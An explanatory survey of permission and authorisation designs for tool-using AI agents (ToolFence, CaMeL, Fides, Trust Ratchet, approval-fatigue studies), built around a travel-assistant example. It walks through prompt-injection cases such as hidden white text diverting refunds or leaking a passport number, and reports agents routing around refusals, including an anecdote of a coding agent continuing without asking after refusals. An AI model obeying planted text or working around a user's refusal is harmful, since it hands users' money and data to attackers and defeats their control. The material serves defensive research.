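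A harder case is an attack that uses the right tool with the wrong argument. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill. An attacker's message proposes paying the same amount to a different account. The tool and the amount are correct, so ToolFence also checks whether the recipient came from the bill. With the model Qwen3-max, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 21.2% to 0%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 2.0 percentage points.

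*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls, and the failures it reports are more informative than its averages. Across AgentDojo's four areas, the malicious actions that the benchmark looks for ran in only one case with one model and two with another. With both models, a calendar event got through because the compiled rule was weaker than the written policy. With the second model, the agent also emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the policy didn't forbid. The benchmark's score missed some other damage. Attackers diverted payments to payees already on the approved list, and in nine cases got the agent to delete things. In all of these cases the checker worked as designed, but the rules were too loose.

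### Actions that are harmless one at a time

Suppose the assistant is allowed to change the bank account for refunds on a booking and to cancel the booking. Either action can be reasonable on its own. But if the assistant follows the white text and changes the account, then cancels, the hotel refunds Ana's €540 to a stranger. A rule applied to one call at a time can't prevent this unless it forbids one of the two actions entirely.

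The enforcement point therefore needs a history. Zhou and Zhang describe a system by Palumbo and colleagues that stores events and the links between them as a graph, and evaluates rules over it in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. A rule for Ana might look like this in simplified form:

deny cancel(b) if changed_refund_account(b, x) and not confirmed_by_ana(x)

Here b is the booking and x is the new account. The first action adds a fact to the history, and that fact changes the result of checking the second action. Zhou and Zhang also cover SEAgent, which searches a graph of agents' interactions for forbidden patterns, and VIGIL, which checks the order of calls and how values pass between them.

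ToolFence keeps its history in a Petri net, a diagram in which an action needs certain counters to go ahead and uses them up when it does. Ana's request would create one counter for booking a room. The first booking would use it up, so an identical second call would fail. Text from a website or an email can never create a counter. Other counters can represent stages, such as having a final price before paying.

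*PolicyGuide* (2026) also enforces the order of steps. It blocks any tool that changes something until every earlier step the policy requires is complete. But a language model judges whether those steps are complete, based on what other tools have returned, so this is only partly a fixed rule.

Running totals are the simplest kind of history, yet *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems. A monitor can add up only the actions it records. If the assistant changes the refund account through the hotel's tool server and cancels by email, two separate monitors may each record one event that looks harmless. A history that ends with the task also misses an attacker who waits until the next task. Some systems also tighten the rules as soon as an agent reads sensitive or untrusted data.

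### After a refusal

Suppose the assistant tries to book a €620 room and the enforcement point refuses. The assistant could look for a cheaper hotel, which is what Ana would want. It could also pay €600 now and ask the hotel to collect the other €20 at the desk. A rule that limits the payment amount would allow this, but a rule that limits the full cost of the stay would block it. Rules should describe the effect Ana wants to prevent, because an agent can often produce the same effect with a different call.

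The wording of a refusal also affects what the agent does next. By default, Progent tells a blocked agent to "try other tools or arguments" and finish the user's task. This works well after an attack, because the agent abandons the attacker's task and returns to the user's. But when the refusal reflects the user's wishes, the same message encourages the agent to look for a way around them.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to agents. One interviewee was using OpenAI's coding agent Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask first, and refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another route. Salerno and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the agent broke a rule; the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected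 the refusals. Although this is a single anecdote, it shows that a user who says "no" may be refusing one action, such as reading a password file, or ruling out anything that requires the password.

An enforcement point could offer both a narrow refusal and a wide one. The narrow refusal blocks the call. The wide one adds a "forbid" rule for the rest of the task, covering every tool that could have the same effect. If Ana won't let the assistant upload her travel dates to one comparison site, the wide refusal stops it from trying the next site. The wide refusal depends on knowing what each tool does, which is the purpose of Zhou and Zhang's effect contracts. Sharma and Shah also suggest using repeated refusals to decide when to slow down, suspend or isolate an agent.

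Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, would require a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that any violation of the code would count as a failure, in response to concerns that AI can go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft hasn't trained its current models on the draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a model trained this way would need the enforcement point, since training can fail and the model can misjudge what the rules cover.

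### Too rigid, or too many to write

Li and colleagues object that a fixed list of tools can leave out a step the task needs. In one of their examples, a website emails the user a one-time code, and the agent has to fetch it to log in. Ana's rules might well block the agent from reading that email, because nobody expected the booking site to send mail from a separate address.

In tests, though, rules have had little effect on how well agents do their tasks. *Jev-Guard* (2026) ran 24 ordinary tasks, and the agent completed 20 of them both with and without rules. ToolFence's loss of 2.0 points is also small, although Conseca's rules reduced its agent's performance more. Rules may interfere more with real errands. The people who wrote the rules in *AgentCap* (2026) had read the benchmark's task descriptions. They fixed the rules before the test, which was good practice, but rule writers won't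 have a list of everything Ana might ask for next month.

Rigid rules are easier to use if they offer an option besides allowing or refusing an action. *Agentao* (2026) can allow an action, deny it, or ask a person. It applies some prohibitions before any other rules, so a broad permission can't override them. When a call lacks a permission, ToolFence sends the missing permission to a separate model for review, then runs its fixed checker on the call again.

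Ana only has to fill in a template, which makes the number of rules less of a problem. Progent also lets an organisation set permanent rules for every task, which a task's own rules cannot weaken. AWS offers a tool that turns sentences such as "Deny junior underwriters from approving decisions" into Cedar.

Automatic translation makes rules easy to write, but someone still has to check whether they are right, as the calendar event in NOMOS shows. Google recommends testing such rules automatically, like any other software, whenever the prompt or the model changes. The table of requests for Ana's trip could be the start of such a test. It has one request that must succeed and four that must fail, and a developer could add the €620 room with €20 due at the desk.

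## Narrowing permissions after the agent reads sensitive or untrusted data

Ana's grant lets the assistant read messages from the airline and write to the hotel. One of the airline's messages contains her passport number. The hotel's reply contains another line of white text, with a request for the guest's assistant to include her passport number "for faster check-in". If the assistant complies, it breaks no rule about recipients or folders, because it is allowed to read the airline's message and write to the hotel. But a stranger has determined what it sent, and the hotel now has a number that Ana gave only to the airline.

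A system can prevent this by withdrawing permissions from the whole task once the assistant has read sensitive or untrusted data. It can also track where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Withdrawing permissions is less precise but simpler to build.

### The Trust Ratchet

Under the Trust Ratchet, part of the Agent Access Model that Silverlock published in August 2026, an agent can lose permissions during a task but never regain them. "Trust" here refers to the permissions the agent still has. The agent loses permissions when it reads something that makes them more dangerous, so losing them doesn't necessarily mean it has misbehaved.

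The order of the steps matters:

1. Before the task starts, the operator lists the events that trigger the ratchet, such as reading a ledger, and the permissions that each event removes.
2. When the agent requests protected data, the software that runs its tools fetches the data but holds it back from the model.
3. The system records the narrower set of permissions. If several events happen at once, it processes them one at a time so that none of the restrictions gets lost.
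4. Every enforcement point switches to the new permissions, discards its saved decisions and stops any work that relied on the old ones. The network closes open connections or checks them again.
5. Each enforcement point acknowledges the change.
6. Once all the acknowledgements have arrived, the model receives the data. If one is missing or late, the data stays where it is.

If the model received the data at step 3, it could send the data out before the network closed the connection. When the system can't tell whether data is sensitive without seeing the content, it has to hold the whole response until it has classified the data.

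In Silverlock's example of the nightly accounting agent, fetching the payment processor's report triggers the ratchet. The agent loses access to the processor and to vendor support, but keeps the two ledgers and the channel where it posts its summary for the finance team. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The original grant allowed support cases, but the narrowed one doesn't, so the tool software blocks the request. The network would separately block a direct connection.

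The finance channel remains open, so Silverlock also restricts what can go through it. The summary has a fixed format with a status and some totals. It has no free-text field, such as "comments", because that would again let the attacker get data out.

Not even a person can restore the lost permissions during the task. If the agent needs vendor support, someone has to authorise a new task in a fresh environment. Protected data carried into the new task keeps its restrictions unless someone with the authority to lower its classification has done so. Without this rule, an agent could regain its lost permissions by saving the ledger to its memory and starting again.

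For Ana's trip, opening the airline's message could remove the assistant's permission to write to the hotel. That would protect her passport number, but the assistant then couldn't answer the hotel's question about her arrival time. An operator can plan around permissions that only narrow when an accounting job runs in the same order every night, but Ana's errand goes back and forth between the airline and the hotel. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will also block harmless work, and suggests using those refusals to improve the next task's template.

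### Two labels on every piece of data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached when software copies, combines or summarises the data. *SPA* (2026) describes the two kinds of label that matter most for agents. A confidentiality label shows how secret the data is, for example by listing who may read it. An integrity label shows how far the system trusts the data's source.

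| Data | Who may read it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Airline's message with her passport number | Ana, airline | Untrusted |
| Hotel's reply | Ana, hotel | Untrusted |
| Draft based on both messages | Ana | Untrusted |

The last row follows from a simple calculation. If one piece of data has readers R₁ and trust level t₁, and another has R₂ and t₂, anything made from both has the label

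(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Only people who may read both sources may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the worse source.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) build two basic rules on these labels in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The agent may take an action with real consequences only if it chose that action based on trusted data. It may send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the contents. The passport email breaks both rules. The rule about readers would keep the number from the hotel even if the white text had fooled the model. The rule about trusted data, used alone, would let Ana deliberately send the hotel her passport number, because the decision came from her.

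Reader labels also help when several people share an agent. If Ana may see the salary file and Ben may not, a summary that draws on the file must keep that restriction when Ben later asks a question, even if the agent saved it while working for Ana. Silverlock suggests using labels for this, but doesn't know of any widely deployed system that enforces them from retrieval to the final answer.

Labels are hard to use with language models. An engineer can often trace which inputs affected the output of ordinary code, but a model's output could depend on anything in its context (all the text it has been given so far). The safe assumption is that it depends on all of it, so after a single email from a stranger, every later decision must be treated as untrusted. Eventually everything has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*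 (2026) calls "label explosion". CaMeL and Fides, two systems from 2025, try to avoid it by keeping risky text away from the model that makes decisions.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses two models. The planning model reads Ana's request and writes a short program. A "quarantined" model reads emails and web pages but can't use any tools. If Ana asks the assistant to email the guest house that Ben mentioned and find out about parking, the program might look like this:

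```
message = get_last_mail(sender="ben")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the guest house's address", message)
send_mail(to=address, text="Do you have parking?")
```

The planning model finishes the program before any software opens Ben's message, so text in the message can't add a fourth line. That text could still trick the quarantined model into returning an attacker's address. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that his two-model design from 2023 had this gap. CaMeL closes it with a special interpreter, the software that runs the program. The interpreter records that the address came from the message, and a rule can then allow mail only to trusted addresses or require Ana's approval for any others.

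CaMeL was very secure in later tests but often failed to complete tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Progent also used. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. The gap may be exaggerated because this was an adapted version of CaMeL run by a competitor.

CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it with five models on a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

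Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contains a planted instruction to also send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planner never sees this instruction, but its program pastes the summary into the instructions for a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treats those instructions as a user's request and adds an email to the outside address. The data leaks even though each agent follows CaMeL's method correctly. The same could happen when Ana's assistant gives her flight agent instructions based on a web page.

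The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter keeps anything a tool returned out of the instructions. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the test can't show what CaMeL adds for that model.

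### Fides: labels in the agent's loop

CaMeL has to write its program in advance, which suits tasks with predictable steps. Microsoft's Fides lets the model choose each step after seeing the previous result, and controls what it sees:

1. A tool returns data with a label on each field.
2. Fides compares each label with the label of the model's context.
3. If showing a field to the model would make the context's label stricter, Fides stores the field in a variable and shows only the variable's name. The model might see who sent an email and when, but not what it says.
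4. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it makes the context's label stricter from then on.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the rules.

If Ana asks the assistant to forward the hotel's confirmation to her manager, the planning model can do so without reading the confirmation. It acts on Ana's request, and the white text never reaches it.

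Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no rules, and none succeeded once they enforced the rules. The rules also blocked many ordinary tasks, and Fides recovered some of them by hiding data in variables:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | Fides with rules |
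|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides did badly on travel because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a better reasoning model, its travel score rose to 68%. Many banking failures occurred because the user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

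Fides tracks data that the agent copies into a message, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant reads Ana's calendar and then asks the hotel only about Thursday, the hotel learns something about her week. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that an attacker can make such leaks efficient. Costa and colleagues deliberately left them out of what Fides covers, because preventing them would mean banning almost every outside action once the agent had read anything secret.

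Developers can now use Fides through Microsoft's Agent Framework, as the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May, although Microsoft's documentation still describes it as experimental.

### Facts without authority

Labels record where data came from, but someone still has to decide what each source is allowed to determine. The hotel that asks the assistant to copy in a second address has no authority to expand Ana's grant, and neither do honest sources. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a trusted directory can identify a partner's contact as Alice, but a retrieved document can't add Bob as a recipient, even if Bob works for the partner. The directory can't add him either, though it may list his correct address.

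A user can give a source some authority in advance. Zhou and Zhang suggest, for example, that an agent could follow instructions in a manager's task list as long as they stay within a fixed set of actions. The authority then comes from the user, and the list can only trigger actions the user has already allowed.

Limiting how much information a source can provide does not settle this question of authority. Fides can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no". Costa and colleagues suggest that a rule could accept such an answer as a basis for consequential actions, since an attacker can't fit instructions into one bit. But Zhou and Zhang point out that if the question is "Is this draft approved for external release?", a bare "yes" is enough to release a confidential draft. An attacker who can edit a document that the quarantined model reads can get that "yes" just by writing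 that the draft is approved.

The system should therefore check who gave the approval, whether that person may approve releases, and which draft and recipient they approved. It must also keep those details when an agent summarises them, because "approved for Alice" can easily become "approved" after two summaries. Zhou and Zhang propose linking each claim in a summary to the original statement and to a record of which decisions the source may influence.

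An assistant often needs to act on a fact from an untrusted source. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) introduces SA-CUA, an agent that works through the screen and can check such facts without asking the user. In the paper's example, the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that hasn't seen that name works out the right one from trusted sources, and ordinary code compares the two names. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but can't argue for a different package. Ana's assistant could likewise compare an address from Ben's message with the one in a hotel directory.

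On one set of tasks, SA-CUA completed 86.2% with no successful attacks, while a screen-using version of CaMeL completed 18.5%. But SA-CUA's method needs an independent source to check information against, so it can't verify a €20 late check-in fee that only the hotel knows about.

### Legitimate work that labels block

*AgentKernel* (2026) compares giving everything in an agent's memory from one session the same label with labeling each item separately. A shared label is safer but less useful, because a single web excerpt can make the whole session's memory unusable. Separate labels keep the rest usable, but the system has to work out which source each item came from. An attacker can write text that obscures an item's source, so that the item gets a looser label than it should. *AgentKernel* accepts this risk and relies on separate limits in the operating system as a backstop.

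Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier systems lost up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because an agent without labels should ask a person before every consequential action. With o3-mini as the model, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks without human help, Fides finished 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia builds on Fides and tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them.

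This argument is persuasive for companies that already require confirmations, but less so for those that let agents run freely, because they would mainly see lost tasks. Labels also don't replace confirmations meant to catch ordinary mistakes, since an assistant that misreads Ana's dates can book the wrong week even if all its data is trusted.

Agents can also get stuck after a label blocks a message. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading more data can't unblock the message, because each new item either leaves the label unchanged or makes it stricter. After a refusal, the paper's system lists the permitted ways forward. It can also start a temporary branch, a copy of the agent that reads the risky material and returns only a few fields in a fixed format. Ana's assistant could use a branch to read the hotel's page and return a price and a date. The system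 would then discard the branch, and the main agent would never see the page.

In 1,320 test runs with three models, no attack on APPA succeeded, and APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. On the office benchmark with GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of tasks, but only 56.5% without branches and 35% without the suggested ways forward, so most of its usefulness came from what happened after a refusal. Attacks succeeded against two Fides configurations in roughly a third of runs on that benchmark, but Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't given Fides rules for several of the things the benchmark tested.

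### The risk in each exception

Every way of relaxing a label relies on something outside the labels being right:

| Exception | What it allows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-off ruling | One exact message, despite its label | The person or model that approves it makes a mistake |
| Cleaning | Code removes secrets and gives the rest a looser label | The code misses a passport number with spaces in it |
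| Temporary branch | A few fields from a risky page | The page tricks the branch into returning a false price |
| Independent check | A value that matches a trusted source | The trusted source is out of date |
| Endorsement | The agent treats a whole email as trusted | The email contains something the user didn't notice |

A one-off ruling does the least lasting damage. In APPA, it covers one exact call and doesn't change the labels, so the next message needs its own ruling. A branch restricts the form of an answer but doesn't ensure that the answer is true. Kravchenko and colleagues let the operator decide whether to treat the answer as trusted.

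Endorsement saves the user the most effort but also carries the most risk. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing ten tasks. The user can endorse the email once and let the agent carry out all ten, instead of approving each action separately. But if Ana opens the hotel's reply, sees a price and cancellation terms, and endorses it, she also endorses the white text she couldn't see. The assistant should show her exactly the text the model will receive, or ask her to confirm only the price.

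## Deciding when to ask a person

Several of the systems described so far leave a decision to the user when they can't make it automatically. Progent prompts Ana to approve a looser rule, and CaMeL can prompt her about an untrusted address. Both prompts request an approval, which is a person's explicit consent to one operation or to a wider grant. An approval protects Ana only if she reads the question, understands it and is willing to say no. Studies from 2026 suggest that people often click "Allow" without much thought, so a designer has to choose carefully which questions to ask her.

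### What Ana could approve

| Arrangement | What Ana does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Clicks "Allow" or "Deny" before every search, message and payment | Most of the questions are trivial |
| Approve a plan | Reads the proposed steps once, before the assistant starts | The assistant may discover later that the plan won't work |
| Set standing rules | Chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action, such as spending money | The rules have to fit cases she hasn't thought of |
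| Answer only above a threshold | Gets a question when an action is costly, unusual or hard to undo | Anything below the threshold runs without her seeing it |

Most products combine more than one method of user control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 production systems and found that 15 asked for approval during a task, 14 let users write rules, and 16 let them set boundaries such as permitted folders.

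*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where the agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. The agent has to ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. Submitting a computing job always needs approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

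Timing matters too, because if the assistant gets the dates wrong at the start and Ana checks only at the end, all the later work is wasted. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated where to place checks to minimise the total time users spend checking, finding errors, correcting them and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. But the model counts only time, so it treats every mistake as one that can be fixed by redoing work. The agent can't undo a non-refundable booking, so Ana has to check before the payment even if a later check would be quicker.

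### Approving 97% of prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users to approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. People can also reject a plan just because it's a poor way to do the job, so the gap between the two figures doesn't prove that they check plans for danger. Still, a plan comes at a natural pause and describes the work in terms the user cares about, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the user with a line of code.

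Users' settings are more worrying. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can run almost any program on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

People who see many prompts start to approve them without scrutiny, a problem usually called approval fatigue. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Attackers may also wear reviewers down on purpose or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety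 Research Priorities* (2026).

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers with its automated reviewer, a model that can block actions itself.

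| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Willison points out that the reviewer would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. But people were a poor backup, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the reviewer missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate didn't change. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two rates for testers come from different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start.

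The artificial setting probably made people look worse. The testers had no files of their own at stake and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. An automated reviewer is also better at catching clearly dangerous commands than actions that are wrong only because of what a particular user wants. And the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

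Data from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, and Anthropic has a product to promote. Even so, the true catch rate would have to be several times higher than 13.6% for approval prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

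### When asking more catches less

If people tire, a system that asks them to review 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that asks them to review five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on modelling and did not test human reviewers, but a rough calculation with Anthropic's rates shows how it could happen.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands, and four dangerous ones are spread evenly among them. A system that asks about all 200 puts one dangerous command in the first 50 prompts, where the user has about a 17% chance of refusing it. The other three come later, at about 5% each. On average the user catches

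0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32

of the four. Another system asks about only 20 commands, but its selection includes three of the dangerous ones. The user then catches 3 × 0.17 = 0.51. The second system does better only because it selects well. If its 20 questions included just one dangerous command, the user would catch 0.17. Neither system can rely on the user alone, since on average she misses more than three of the four.

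### Yan's simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like Ana, 113 US residents who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of sorting mail, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven overreached, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. These included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

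| Arrangement | People | Who decided | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | The participant decided on all 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | A model let 8 actions run and passed 10 to the participant | 53.9% |
| User-written rules | 35 | The participant set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

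The rules did badly mainly because most of them postponed the decision. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. None of the tasks required private data, so participants could have chosen "never" for it without hindering any task, but 23 of 35 still chose "ask". When the assistant then asked to read their private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed, compared with 12 of the 34 people who had per-action approval.

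That last comparison is a little unfair, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt, so the more permissive ones were left to answer it. This can't explain the 20.1-point deficit, which also counts automatic blocks. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the study doesn't test this. Yan also notes that the four categories were coarse and that nobody had real money or data at stake.

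Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that an approval system works. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never", and suggests showing people how many questions they will have to answer later if they choose it.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In Anthropic's study, people caught 13.6% of the bad actions, and automated review did far better. In Yan's study, people working without a reviewer blocked 59.6%, and adding a reviewer didn't help.

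Anthropic's reviewer could block a command, while Yan's could only refer an action to the participant. Yan's reviewer referred all seven overreaches, but the participants then approved 46.1% of them. If it had been able to block actions, it would have stopped all seven, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

The people were also in different situations. Yan's participants' only task was to judge 18 plain-language requests, more than a third of which were overreaches. Anthropic's testers were busy coding when a single dangerous command appeared.

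What counts as a mistake can also depend on the user. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous whichever user is asked, but whether the assistant should add $12 travel insurance depends on the traveller, and some of Yan's participants may have wanted it. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can't answer such questions if the user has never stated the relevant preference.

So fixed rules or an automated reviewer should refuse what no user would want, and a person should answer questions about what she herself prefers. For Ana's trip, this might mean:

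| The assistant wants to | Response |
|---|---|
| Compare hotels on public websites | Allow |
| Ask the Hotel Miramar about parking | Allow and log |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | Allow and tell Ana |
| Pay €540 for a non-refundable room | Ask Ana |
| Open a bank letter | Deny without asking |

The method in the third row lets the user undo an agent's changes instead of approving them beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds the changes until the user reviews them together at the end. It still asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a disclosure. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as with the usual permission prompts, and interrupted users less.

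### What products offer

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They looked for low effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that always gives the same answer. None of the 21 proposals fully achieved all three.

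The commercial agents tended to use either frequent prompts or automated review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users about every action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. They couldn't set any permissions in its agent mode, which controls a remote browser. Claude's chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it sometimes created an email draft without asking. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. That inference may have been reasonable, but a user who selects "Needs approval" expects to be asked.

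Taking back permission was also difficult. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner couldn't revoke access to a folder within the app, and old sessions still had access when reopened. These products change quickly, and in October Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans. This reduces the prompts but makes it more important that users can see what the reviewer allowed.

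### Reusing an approval within bounds

Choosing "Allow once" leads to too many prompts, and choosing "Always allow" can approve actions the user never imagined. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConLeash, a system that offers choices between the two.

Suppose the assistant wants to email the Miramar about Ana's arrival time. ConLeash describes the call by the source, destination and sensitivity of its data, and by what the action does. Ana could then approve only this message, any similar message to the Miramar, or any similar message to a hotel. If she approves similar messages to the Miramar, the assistant can later ask about parking without another prompt. ConLeash prompts her again if a message is going to a new address or contains her passport number.

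Written as a condition, a call with description φ can run if Ana has approved some φ′ such that

φ ⊑ φ′

which means that φ is no broader than φ′ in any of the four respects. Ana can also add prohibitions in plain language, such as "never email my bank letters", which no later approval overrides.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which agents went beyond an earlier approval 291 times. ConLeash detected 278 of these, while "Always allow" would have detected none. Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped only six, but it checks whether an action is dangerous in itself rather than whether it exceeds an earlier approval. It therefore allowed an agent to delete a folder in a different project from the one the user had approved.

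In a user study, 16 people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. With ConLeash they chose a reusable approval in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary "Always allow", and earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the agent's calls. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. These results are encouraging but limited, because the sample was small and one of the researchers moderated every session. Preferring a prompt also doesn't show that people would use it to refuse a bad request. ConLeash relies on a language model to describe each call, and the model can be wrong. ConLeash also can't express "for today", so Ana's expiry date would need a separate check.

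A reusable approval should come from a deliberate choice like this, and a system shouldn't infer one from repeated clicks. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. If Ana approves ten messages in a row, she may trust the recipient or just be tired of the prompts.

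### Checking that Ana is there

Suppose Ana connects the assistant at nine in the morning and leaves her laptop open on her desk. At four, the assistant is ready to pay for the non-refundable room. Its token has the right scope and hasn't expired, but anyone in the office could click "Allow".

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), from a company that sells login software, separates two questions that developers often confuse: whether the agent has permission for an operation, and whether the user is present and has proved it recently. If the agent lacks permission, MCP's step-up authorisation can request a wider scope. If the user hasn't recently proved they are present, they need to sign in again. Widening the scope in that case would make things worse, because it would give the agent more authority when nobody may be watching.

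An OAuth standard, RFC 9470, covers the second case. It lets a service reply that the user's sign-in is too old or too weak, and state how recent the next one must be. As of September 2026, MCP's authorisation rules didn't include it. Until they do, WorkOS recommends that developers build their own approval page and tie each approval to:

- the user, as identified by the verified token and never by something the model wrote;
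- the exact operation, including a hash of its arguments, so that the agent can't get approval for a €54 payment and use it for €540;
- a fresh sign-in, for example with a fingerprint.

The approval should work once and expire soon. The approval page must also check that the person opening it is the one whose agent made the request, because otherwise an attacker could start a request and trick Ana into completing it.

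A fingerprint shows that Ana is there, but she can still touch the sensor without reading what she is approving. If every hotel search required a fingerprint, she would soon touch the sensor by reflex.

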